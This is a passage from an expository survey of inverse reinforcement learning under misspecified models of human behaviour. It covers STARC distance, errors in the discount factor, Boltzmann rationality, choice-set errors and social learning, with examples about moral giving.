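In this set-up the wrong model fits the data perfectly, because Skalse and Abate's learner can choose from a vast range of reward functions and always finds one that accounts for everything the person does. The data therefore give it no sign that its model is wrong. A learner that predicts believers in aid will give 90% of the time could at least detect that a woman who gives three times in ten matches neither of its predictions.

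Whether *R*<sub>h</sub> is good enough depends on how it is used, so the 2023 paper defines two standards. The weaker one requires *R*<sub>h</sub> and *R\** to have the same optimal policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a helper can't achieve the best policy and has to choose among the others.

### Errors that leave the best act in place

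A learner that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error, even by the weaker standard, because it takes a person's mistakes for the right thing to do. Even if the person is optimal, her behaviour reveals only her best actions, not how she ranks the rest.

A learner does much better if it assumes Boltzmann rationality. It will then recover the right optimal policies whenever the person takes every action with some probability and, in every situation, her best actions are her most likely ones. Her mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. Skalse and Abate proved that these two conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

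The full ranking is harder to infer. Suppose a person has three options, worth 10, 9 and 0 to her. She picks the best one 80% of the time and otherwise errs at random, picking each of the others 10% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 equates the difference in value between two options with the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It infers that the best option is worth ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.08, more than each of the others, and that the other two are equally good. A helper relying on this learner will give her the best option if it is available, but otherwise will be indifferent between the option worth 9 and the one worth 0.

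By the stronger standard, a learner that uses the Boltzmann model can safely be wrong only about the value of β. If it assumes half the true β, it infers values that are twice as large, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The same holds for the weight on randomness in the maximum causal entropy model. But this works only if a single β describes everything a person does. If she is three times as reliable in decisions about money as in decisions about promises, a learner that assumes one β will overestimate how much money matters to her, relative to promises, by a factor of three.

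The woman who believes aid is required but gives only three times in ten also falls outside the guarantee. Because she refuses more often than she gives, a Boltzmann learner will conclude that she thinks refusing is better. No positive β can prevent this, since a Boltzmann-rational person with any positive β chooses the better of two options more than half the time. If she gave seven times in ten, the learner would get her ranking right even with a badly wrong β. The theorem therefore helps moral learning only where people usually do what they think best.

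### How far apart two reward functions are

The 2023 paper treated an inferred reward as either right or wrong, so it could not distinguish a small error from a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the error instead.

The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers doesn't work for this purpose. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand puts it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A reward function with tiny values is very close to its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

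They used the STARC distance, short for "standardised reward comparison", which removes the differences that don't matter before it compares anything. Two kinds of change to a reward function leave the ranking of policies alone, apart from rescaling. One is potential shaping, which also leaves behaviour unchanged under maximum causal entropy, as Kang showed. It adds

$$\gamma P(s') - P(s)$$

to the reward for passing from state *s* to state *s′*, where *P* can be any function of the state. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Among all the reward functions that differ from *R* only in these two ways, let *c(R)* be the smallest, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared values. The distance is then

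$$d(R_1, R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\| \frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|} \right\|.$$

Dividing by the length removes differences of scale, so the distance depends only on the direction of each reward function. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that ranks policies is 0.5 from one that is indifferent among them all. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated. By the formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and reward functions at right angles are about 0.71 apart. Either way, 0.5 is a large error. In the example with three options, the inferred values are 0.46 from the true ones, even though the right option has the highest inferred value.

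Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, justified the measure by connecting it to regret. Write *J*<sub>1</sub>(π) for the total that policy π can expect under the true reward *R*<sub>1</sub>. Suppose a helper switches from π<sub>1</sub> to π<sub>2</sub> because the learned reward *R*<sub>2</sub> ranks π<sub>2</sub> at least as high. Its loss by the true reward obeys

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1, R_2)$$

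for some constant *U*. There is a matching lower bound: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small loss in the worst case, and any other measure with this property agrees with STARC up to constant factors. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan had earlier derived bounds using ordinary distance, which Skalse and Abate consider the wrong measure.

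With this distance they could describe exactly which errors a Boltzmann learner tolerates. The reward it infers is always within ε of the true one if and only if, for every reward *R*, a person with reward *R* behaves exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person would with some reward within ε of *R*. So the learner tolerates a mistake about how people act only if the mistake has the same effect on behaviour as a small change in what they want.

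### People who are nearly indifferent

A model can fail this condition even if it always predicts nearly the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate proved that for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, an arbitrarily small error in the predicted policy can completely reverse the inferred ranking.

Small errors about people can yield badly wrong values because some people hardly care which option they get. With β = 1, a person who values A over B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and a person who values B over A by the same amount chooses A 49.75% of the time. A learner whose predictions are off by half a percentage point can mistake one person for the other.

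Skalse and Abate concede that this example is not very worrying by itself, since people with almost no preferences are presumably rare. But they show that excluding reward functions with small values doesn't help, because adding a large amount of potential shaping to the nearly indifferent person's reward function makes its values large without changing her behaviour.

The padded reward function still describes someone who is almost indifferent between policies, so a better restriction would exclude such people. Suppose the learner knows that the differences in reward that affect a person's behaviour are neither tiny nor enormous compared with the randomness in her choices. Standardised reward functions that meet this condition form a closed and bounded set. Boltzmann-rational people whose reward functions are far apart within this set must have policies that differ by at least some minimum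 amount, so a small enough error in predicted behaviour guarantees a small error in values. The theorem therefore matters most where values have little influence on behaviour.

Morality may sometimes be like this. Suppose people who think aid is required give on 22% of occasions, and people who think it optional give on 20%. A learner that overestimates both rates by three points, at 25% and 23%, will classify the first group as thinking aid optional, because 22% is closer to 23% than to 25%. By Berk's theorem, it will become certain of this wrong classification as the record grows. The same three-point error would do no harm if the first group gave on 70% of occasions.

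### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

The 2023 paper showed that a learner with the wrong discount factor might infer the wrong optimal policies. It presumed that a nearly right discount factor would at least lead to similar policies. The 2024 paper proved that this is not guaranteed. If actions have some effect on what happens next, a learner whose model ignores potential shaping cannot be sure of an error below 0.5, however close its assumed discount factor is to the true one. All three standard models ignore potential shaping.

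The derivation is short. A learner that assumes a discount factor γ<sub>1</sub> cannot detect an added term γ<sub>1</sub>*P(s′)* − *P(s)*, because at that discount factor the term never affects what anyone does. Now judge the same term at the person's true discount factor, γ<sub>2</sub>:

$$\gamma_1 P(s') - P(s) = \left[\gamma_2 P(s') - P(s)\right] + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2) P(s').$$

The part in square brackets is potential shaping at γ<sub>2</sub>, so it makes no difference to her ranking of policies. The remainder does make a difference. If γ<sub>1</sub> is 0.95, γ<sub>2</sub> is 0.94 and *P* is 1,000 in some state, the learner's reward function can contain a spurious reward of

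$$(0.95 - 0.94) \times 1{,}000 = 10$$

every time she enters that state. If nothing else in her life is worth more than a point or two, a helper relying on this reward function will keep sending her there.

Skalse and Abate explain the mechanism with the example of a person who can go straight to her destination or stop somewhere on the way. With the numbers above, the added term gives her 950 points for going to the stop and takes away 1,000 when she leaves it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.95, that later loss is equivalent to losing 950 points now, so it exactly cancels the gain. At 0.94, it is equivalent to losing only 940, so stopping gives her a net gain of 10 points.

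The learner could avoid this trouble by using its own discount factor whenever it acts on what it has learned. But the person's true reward function may also contain a loan that is worth nothing at her discount factor and something at the learner's. Two people might share the same modest aims, but with a huge loan of this kind added to one's rewards and subtracted from the other's. They behave identically, so the learner gives the same answer for both. At the learner's discount factor, their rankings of policies are almost opposite, and the distance between their rewards is almost 1. Any single answer must therefore be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one person's rewards.

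An ambiguity that would be harmless under the right model thus causes errors once the model is slightly wrong. Skalse's doctoral thesis analyses partial identifiability and misspecification in a single framework.

### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

A similar result applies to errors about the environment's dynamics, the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate imagine an agent moving across a grid with a slippery floor. When it steps right, it lands directly to the right or on either of the diagonals on that side, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 point for each landing. Another might give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1 point. With matching penalties on the left, the two produce the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where the agent always lands where it intends, the first rewards moving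 right and the second rewards moving left. A learner that thinks the floor is dry will infer the same reward function in both cases.

The moral counterpart is a mistake about what people expect their acts to cause. Suppose a woman gives coins to a man in the street, thinking he is equally likely to spend them on food or drink. She may value his buying food at 3 and his buying drink at −1, so that giving is worth 1 to her on average. Or she may value food at −1 and drink at 3, which gives the same average. In either case, a learner that assumes the money always goes on food will infer that she values his buying food at 1, which has the right sign in the first case but the wrong sign in the second.

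A learner can also be wrong about what a person is able to do. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a learner thinks a person can do something she can't, it may infer that she strongly prefers not to do it. A learner that overestimates how much poor people can spare would conclude that they see no duty to give.

### What a worst case leaves open

These theorems are about guarantees, and a guarantee fails if the learner could confuse just one pair of reward functions, even if it would do well with almost every person it is likely to meet.

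The pairs that break them also become more extreme as the learner's error shrinks. With an error of 0.01 in the discount factor, a spurious reward of 10 requires a *P* of 1,000, and with an error of 0.0001 it requires 100,000. Similarly, if the learner puts the woman with the coins' chance of food at 51% and she puts it at 50%, reversing the sign takes values such as −99 for food and 101 for drink. For any one person with definite preferences, a Boltzmann learner's error fades as its discount factor approaches the right one, provided it chooses small reward functions over large ones that fit equally well. The theorem rules out a single bound that covers every possible person.

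Skalse and Abate make this point themselves, and suggest that restricting the allowed reward functions could remove some of their negative results. In an example from the 2023 paper, a person's reward depends on only one kind of step and is zero for everything else. Reward then can't be moved between steps, so a wrong discount factor no longer matters. More generally, one could choose a set of reward functions that very probably contains the true one, and seek a guarantee for that set alone. A learner that looks for simple reward functions would be safe if people's real values were simple and the model were robust for all simple reward functions. Neither paper shows that the standard models have this robustness.

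A restriction must also keep the true reward function, which is harder for morality than for most engineering problems. The cases that break the guarantees involve very large values that nearly cancel. An engineer can exclude these without much risk, but many people believe that some outcomes are enormously worse than others, or that a tiny chance of catastrophe can outweigh a large everyday benefit. A learner that excluded extreme values for robustness would rule out these views before seeing any evidence. If it kept extreme values, a small mistake about the probability people assign to a catastrophe could reverse its inference about how much they care.

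The theorems show that accuracy about behaviour cannot by itself guarantee that a learner avoids badly wrong values. Any guarantee must also rest on limits to what people might value, which are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann thought a learner would need. The theorems do not show that a learner with a slightly wrong model will usually infer badly wrong values.

### The weight of future generations

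Some errors about discounting grow large without any contrived rewards, because discounting compounds. Suppose people will pay a tenth as much to prevent a death in a hundred years as to prevent one today. A learner wants to know what weight, *w*, their morality gives to a life in the future compared with a life now. Part of the difference may come from impatience, which they would not defend if someone pointed it out. If impatience multiplies the importance of everything by γ for each year of delay, then

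$$w\,\gamma^{100} = 0.1.$$

The learner's answer depends on the γ it assumes.

| Yearly discount factor assumed | Inferred moral weight of a life in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 0.97 | 2.1 |
| 0.96 | 5.9 |

Every row fits the payments exactly. A learner that assumes no impatience will conclude that people think a future life counts for a tenth of a present one, and may infer a theory that permits leaving serious harms to later generations. If the learner assumes a yearly discount factor of 0.98, people seem to think that future lives count for nearly as much as present ones, and at 0.97, about twice as much. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely, so an error of one or two percentage points a year is easy to make.

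A learner given that *w* is the same for all future generations could infer γ from how quickly payments fall as the harms become more distant. But people may sincerely think that they owe less to more distant descendants. In that case *w* also falls with distance, and the learner can infer only the product from the payments. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, conclude that IRL can also be insufficient to characterise the preferences of people who do not discount at a constant rate.

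### Ninety-nine boring days

Long plans also cause trouble because nearly opposite accounts of a person's values can agree about most of the plan. In Steinhardt and Evans' example of the person who spends 99 days on a boring task, the right account of her values and the nearly opposite one disagree only about day 100.

Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses. On the first, she enjoys boring work, so she has a 99% chance of working on each of the first 99 days and a 1% chance of doing what she actually does on day 100. On the second, she dislikes the work and wants the goal. If the second hypothesis also gives her a 99% chance of working each day, and a 99% chance of taking the goal at the end, the full record favours it by 99 to 1. But suppose the learner slightly underestimates how hard people work for their goals, and expects someone with this goal to take a day off one day in ten.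 The odds become

$$\frac{0.99^{99} \times 0.01}{0.90^{99} \times 0.99} \approx 127$$

to 1 in favour of the hypothesis that she enjoys boring work. The wrong hypothesis wins as soon as the learner's figure for her diligence falls below about 94.5%. Its mistake about each day is small, but it repeats the mistake 99 times and sees the decisive evidence once.

Often the learner won't see day 100. Steinhardt and Evans observe that most records of behaviour are short snapshots of many people, and that longer records have systematic gaps. A website may log every evening a student spends reading course notes but have no record of the exam, or of the job she got because she passed it.

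The obvious test is to offer the person a short cut to her goal. If she wants the goal, she will take it, while a learner that thinks she enjoys the work will predict that she carries on. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that a learner might give extra weight to predictions like this, which depend closely on what the person values. But the test has limits. They also describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking may therefore be false even though it predicts his behaviour well across a wide range of imagined circumstances.

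Moral plans can take much longer than 99 days. Someone who works at a bank for thirty years to give her fortune away at the end will seem, on almost every day, to want to be rich. Someone who makes compromises for years to get a law passed will seem to have few principles. A learner that scores theories by how well they predict ordinary days will tend to underrate moral commitments that are rarely visible in behaviour.

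### When people learn from one another

The cases so far have one learner watching people who already know what they value. But people also form their views by watching each other. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) finds that when they do, a small error about other people can do unlimited damage. The paper is about economic and social facts, such as the quality of a new product.

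In their model, everyone in a large population starts with one private clue about the truth. In each period, everyone meets a random stranger and sees which of two actions the stranger takes. That action depends on the stranger's beliefs and tastes. If people know how tastes vary across the population, they can allow for this, and everyone eventually learns the truth. But for any given answer, there are arbitrarily small errors about the distribution of tastes that make almost everyone certain of that answer, whatever the truth is.

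A simplified version with fake reviewers shows how. Let the quality of a product lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that when everyone believes the quality is *q*, a fraction *q* of honest people recommend it. Another 2% of the population are paid to recommend it regardless, but people think that only 1% are. The fraction who recommend the product is 0.02 + 0.98*q*. People expect 0.01 + 0.99*q*, which is smaller unless *q* is 1, so they raise their estimate to

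$$q' = \frac{0.01 + 0.98\,q}{0.99}.$$

If the true quality is 0.3 and people start out believing this, their estimate rises to only 0.307 after one round. But they now recommend the product slightly more often, which surprises everyone again and raises the estimate further. After a hundred rounds the estimate is about 0.75, and after five hundred it is above 0.99. It stops rising only when expected and actual behaviour agree, at a quality of 1.

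The true quality doesn't affect where the process stops. Frick and colleagues call this decoupling. People rely less and less on their original clues and more and more on each other's behaviour, which reflects the truth only through beliefs that are already drifting. Eventually, what people see usually matches what they expect, so nothing prompts them to look for the mistake. Where their beliefs end up depends on the error. If people underestimate how varied tastes are, for example, they settle on the same middling answer whatever the truth is. In general, people become certain of the same answer across a range of different truths, so their final beliefs track the truth only coarsely.

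A single learner who keeps receiving direct evidence is much less vulnerable to small errors. Frick and colleagues use Berk's theorem to show that, for such a learner, a small enough error about the evidence leads to a small error in the conclusion. Bohren and Hauser found similar robustness in a different family of models in which people learn from each other. The key condition is that some evidence continues to depend directly on the truth. The collapse does not occur if people receive fresh and informative private clues in every period. A minority who know exactly how tastes vary and how many others are mistaken can also keep everyone else close to the truth. But if the minority are even slightly wrong about how many others are mistaken, the collapse can return and affect them too.

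The effect of a small error also depends on how many answers are possible. When there are only a few, a slightly surprising observation still fits the answer people expected better than any other, so they don't change their minds. Frick and colleagues proved that for any finite number of answers there is a level of error below which everyone learns the truth, and that this level shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows.

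Applied to morality, the model predicts that a society could become certain of a moral view that has little to do with the considerations that first supported it. Suppose people judge how much they owe strangers mainly by watching what others give, and slightly underestimate how selfish others are. They will mistake some of that selfishness for evidence that less is owed, give less themselves, and so mislead the next observer. A learner that later studies this society will find wide agreement, and will give that agreement too much weight if it treats each person's view as independent evidence.

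How far this happens depends on whether people keep having moral experiences of their own, such as meeting someone in need, that would correct them whatever their neighbours do. It also depends on how many possible answers the moral question has. If the question is whether an act is required, permitted or forbidden, there are only three, so a society can misread other people to some extent and still get it right. There are many more possible answers to how much of one's income one ought to give away, and a much smaller misreading could lead everyone to the wrong one.

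## The view that better models of people bring better inferences

Alice put off her work until the last of nine days, which misled Steinhardt and Evans's first learner. They ran a second learner on the same record, with a model that allowed for her discounting the future hyperbolically, to an unknown degree. This learner never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the work.

Suppose Alice divides the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *d*. Doing the work is worth −1 to her on the day she does it, and finishing is worth 2.5, which she receives a day later. Working today is therefore worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33, so she waits. She makes the same comparison each day and keeps waiting until the last day, when she does the work because the only alternative is to get nothing. A learner that considers this pattern of discounting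 can explain why someone who values finishing two and a half times as much as she dislikes the work would delay for eight days.

The extra hypothesis helps only if it covers the mistake the person actually makes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she misjudged how long the writing would take. A learner that explained this by hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a helper that acted on this inference might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

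### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether the error in the inferred values shrinks as the behavioural model improves. They represent a person's values as a list of numbers, θ\*. The learner chooses the list θ̃ under which its model makes the record of her behaviour most probable. The error in values is the ordinary distance between the two lists. The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with her values.

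Their first result is discouraging. If actions vary continuously, then for any assumed model, any record of behaviour and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model in every situation but whose values are far from the inferred ones. The squared distance between the two sets of values is more than half the largest possible.

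The construction places a narrow spike of probability around each recorded action. Suppose a learner observes what share of their income people give away, and sees someone give exactly 10%. It infers that she feels a strong duty to give. But people who feel almost no duty might be unusually likely to give amounts very close to 10%. The range is so narrow that they still rarely give an amount within it, so the learner's model of them is almost perfect on average. The one recorded gift falls inside the range, where the model is wrong. Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it unlikely to occur in practice.

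Their second result is a guarantee. If behaviour is strongly log-concave in the values, with constant *c*, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\left[D\left(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\right)\right],$$

where π\* is the person's true behaviour, π̃ is the learner's model of it, and the average on the right runs over the situations she actually meets. Halving the model's divergence halves the largest squared error in values that the theorem permits.

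Strong log-concavity concerns the curve that shows how probable an action is, on a logarithmic scale, as the values change. The curve must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature *c*. With unlimited data, a short argument then gives the bound. Let *f*(θ) be the average log-probability that the learner's model assigns to the person's actions if her values are θ. The learner picks θ̃, where *f* is highest, and because *f* falls away from its peak at least as fast as the parabola,

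$$f(\tilde\theta) - f(\theta^*) \ge \frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2.$$

The left side cannot exceed the model's divergence, because the model's score at the true values falls short of a perfect prediction's score by exactly that divergence, and no other values can score better than a perfect prediction. Multiplying by 2/*c* gives the theorem. Only the learner's model has to be log-concave for this argument. Hong and colleagues also assume that the person's true behaviour is log-concave, and one step in their published proof averages over the wrong distribution, an error that this shorter argument avoids.

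A single choice between giving and refusing illustrates the sizes involved. Let θ be the strength of someone's duty to give, and suppose the learner assumes she is Boltzmann-rational, so it expects her to give with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>). If it considers only strengths that imply giving between 10% and 90% of the time, *c* is 0.09. A person with θ\* = 1 should give 73% of the time. If forgetfulness lowers this to 70%, the divergence is 0.0024, and the theorem limits the error in θ to 0.23. The actual error is 0.15. But if she gives 30% of the time, the divergence is 0.40 and the theorem permits an error of 3.0, which is enough to turn a strong duty into a strong aversion. The learner infers a θ of −0.85, which has the wrong sign.

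Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for two specific mistakes, and in both cases the bound grows in proportion to the mistake. For a wrong discount factor it is

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions and *R*<sub>max</sub> the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, this comes to 100. The learner who expected believers in aid to give 90% of the time, when they really gave 30%, had a divergence of only 1.03. So the formula establishes that the error vanishes as the discount factors converge, but it is far too loose to reassure anyone about a realistic mistake.

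Log-concavity can also fail. As Hong and colleagues explain, it requires that once an action has become less attractive as some value rises, it does not become more attractive again as the value rises further. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. However, the researchers found a case in a small maze where going up is best when a certain reward is low or high, but not in between. Similarly, a woman might tell a friend a hard truth if she cares little about him or a great deal, but keep quiet if she cares moderately. Her honesty then fits two very different degrees of affection, and a small error in the model can switch the learner's inference from one to the other.

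### Mazes, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing three 8-by-4 mazes to test whether ordinary biases behave like the adversarial construction. Reaching the goal was worth 3, a nearer stopping place was worth 1, and lava trapped anyone who fell in. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. The learner had to infer only the value of the goal, from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of a stray move and headed for the distant goal too boldly. Others discounted the future too steeply and settled for the stopping place. With both biases, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences produced small errors.

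They found the same pattern in a computer game where the player lands a spacecraft and the learner must infer where the landing pad is. The simulated players either misjudged their engines' power or were still learning to fly.

Ten real people then played a simplified version of the game. They tended to neglect gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the group, and gave the learner a series of models that mixed this imitation with near-perfect play. As the share of imitated human play rose, the error in the inferred location fell, with no sign that the inference suddenly failed.

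This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a fairly favourable case. The learner had only one unknown number to find, and its models moved directly towards the truth because each included a larger share of the behaviour it had to explain. Psychologists revising their account of weakness of will have no such direct way to improve it.

### Why both sets of theorems can be true

Skalse and Abate raise three objections to the work of Hong and colleagues. They argue that ordinary distance is a poor measure of how much two reward functions differ. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases, and rely on strong log-concavity without establishing when to expect it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge all three as limitations.

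The objection about distance is correct, and it explains how the two sides can agree about people who are nearly indifferent. A learner that mistakes one such person for another with opposite preferences makes a tiny error by ordinary distance but the largest possible error by the STARC distance. This difference doesn't matter in the mazes, because the unknown value has a fixed scale and the learner is given that the stopping place is worth 1. Skalse and Abate describe STARC as a demanding measure and suggest that other measures might yield weaker guarantees.

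The other two objections are about the same thing. A curve that bends downwards everywhere has only one peak, so strong log-concavity implies a unique best answer. If a learner can add potential shaping to a reward without changing the behaviour it predicts, the curve is flat in that direction, *c* is zero, and the bound is infinite. Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount rates depends on this ambiguity. Hong and colleagues' positive result therefore applies once someone has removed the ambiguity, and Skalse and Abate's negative results apply until then.

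Economists remove the ambiguity in the reward by a convention that fixes the reward of one action in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, under a normalisation of this kind, errors in the estimated behaviour cause only limited errors in the reward. The limit depends on the discount factor and on how well the data cover the relevant situations. That result concerns errors from limited data, and a wrong behavioural model is harder to deal with. A learner with the right discount factor can set the reward for doing nothing to zero for convenience, but if its discount factor is wrong, the guarantee holds only if doing nothing really is worth zero to the person in every situation.

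*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people who are slightly mistaken about their objective, or more or less random than the learner thinks. It proves that the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour would, apart from the usual error due to limited data. But this more recent guarantee too starts from a favourable assumption, that the person behaves as the learner's model would predict for someone with similar values. Skalse and Abate had found this condition to be necessary.

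Although log-concavity is an obscure condition, a learner can check whether it holds, because the argument above requires it only of the learner's own model. It holds for one-off choices under Boltzmann rationality if the value of each option is a weighted sum of known features, the weights lie in a limited range, and the options vary enough to reveal every weight. It can fail when people plan many steps ahead.

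If people's moralities differ only in a few weights, such as how much they value a stranger's welfare compared with their own, small errors about behaviour should therefore cause small errors about morality. But Hong and colleagues' guarantee does not apply if a morality can attach any value to any situation.

### The kind of mistake matters more than its size

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested what happens when a learner assumes the right kind of mistake but the wrong strength. They altered the standard equation for planning in eight ways to represent short-sightedness, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control and other biases. They used simulated people because finding out what real subjects valued would have required a correct account of the subjects' irrationality. The simulated people acted in 20 random worlds with ten states and two actions each, and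 the learner had to identify their reward function from 64 candidates.

A learner that treated these people as Boltzmann-rational would often have done better to ignore the evidence and keep its prior. A learner that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength still did much better than the Boltzmann learner in many cases. When people looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, even a learner that wrongly assumed they discounted the future steeply came closer to their values than one that assumed they were merely noisy. Skalse and Abate cite these experiments as confirmation that reducing misspecification can reduce the error.

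Chan and colleagues also found that irrational people can be more informative than rational ones. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and the learner inferred which of four sets of preferences the driver had. Far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever they wanted. Among short-sighted drivers, those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, so the learner could identify them.

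| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Typical probability the learner gives to the true preferences |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

These figures are the learner's average logarithmic score converted into a probability. Guessing at random among the four options would also give the true one a probability of 25%, so the learner learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted drivers. Chan and colleagues proved that in some worlds rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while irrational behaviour reveals it completely. In the random worlds, a learner with the right model inferred the reward better from seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at some strength of each, than from perfect rationality.

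This has a moral counterpart. A person with perfect self-control who thinks aid is required will give every time, whether she thinks the duty is weighty or slight. A person with a weak will may give more often the more the duty matters to her, so a learner could infer how much it matters from how often she lapses, provided it knows that these are lapses.

Shah and colleagues had reported a similar contrast between harmless and ruinous mistakes two years earlier. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving through 14-by-14 mazes and measured how much of the available reward a helper would collect by acting on the values each learner inferred. One learner used an exact planning calculation and assumed that people were close to optimal. The other three used a neural network that could only approximate planning. One of these assumed optimality, another assumed Boltzmann rationality, and the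 third learned how people plan from 7,000 examples with known rewards.

| Simulated person | Exact, assumes near-optimality | Network, assumes optimality | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Network, learns how people plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Hyperbolic discounter | 96.1% | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Underconfident | 98.9% | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% |
| Optimal with random noise | 8.7% | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
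| Hyperbolic discounter with noise | 47.7% | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Average of all twelve | 71.9% | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

The exact learner had the wrong model of the hyperbolic discounters and the underconfident people, but it performed almost as well, probably because these people usually still reached the best square. When people acted with some randomness, which its model did not allow for, it failed almost completely. Learning how people plan gave the best average performance, but Shah and colleagues were disappointed because the network's crude planning made it do more than ten percentage points worse than the exact calculation on optimal people.

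A learner can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A learner that assumes she compared the two packets will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

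They simulated five kinds of error about a person's options, with 24 cases of each, and compared the results with those of a learner that knew the true options. The median loss was zero for every kind. When the person really had the best option, the average loss was also close to zero, because errors that hurt the learner in some cases helped it in others. When the person lacked the best option and also had some options that the learner did not know about, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. In such cases, every other option on the learner's list may be better than the one she chose, which leads the learner to conclude that she wanted the worst one.

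Someone who gives to a wasteful charity because she has heard of no other is in the same position as the shopper. A learner that assumes she weighed it against every charity in the country will infer that she cares little about how much good her money does. A more accurate estimate of her generosity will not correct this error.

### Better predictions and worse values

The view that better models bring better inferences is most doubtful when "better" means "better at predicting what people do". In Shah and colleagues' experiments, one version of the learner inferred both people's values and how they plan, without first assuming that people are nearly optimal. It predicted the moves of optimal people in new mazes more accurately than any other version, at 72%, but a helper that acted on the values it inferred collected only 2.6% of the available reward. The exact learner predicted these people's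 moves least accurately, at 26%, partly because several moves are often equally good. Yet it inferred the best values, which earned 98% of the reward. The first learner failed because of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and an initial assumption that people are roughly competent was enough to raise its average reward from 2.6% to 86%.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, found a less extreme case among people who act to teach. Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is as likely to walk on the grass as on the pavement, while a person who wants to teach the robot will deliberately choose the grass. A robot that expects teaching will become far too sure that grass is forbidden if it sees someone who isn't teaching keep to the pavement.

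Milli and Dragan proved that, when the person and the robot share the same goal, mistaking ordinary conduct for a lesson is never better than the opposite mistake of taking a teacher's conduct at face value. A robot that takes conduct at face value is by definition the best partner for someone who is not teaching, so replacing it with a robot that expects lessons cannot help her. Someone who teaches a robot that takes conduct at face value also does at least as well with it as someone who does not teach.

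They tested this on records of 60 people, who crossed grids in which tiles of three colours could be safe or costly. Some people earned money only for their own route, while others also earned money when a learner did well after watching them. As predicted, the robot did worst when it expected teaching and got ordinary conduct. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the literal one, but the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of the people trying to teach fitted the model of teaching better than the model of ordinary conduct. A mixture of the two models predicted their behaviour much better than either alone, but giving the mixture to the robot did not improve its inferences.

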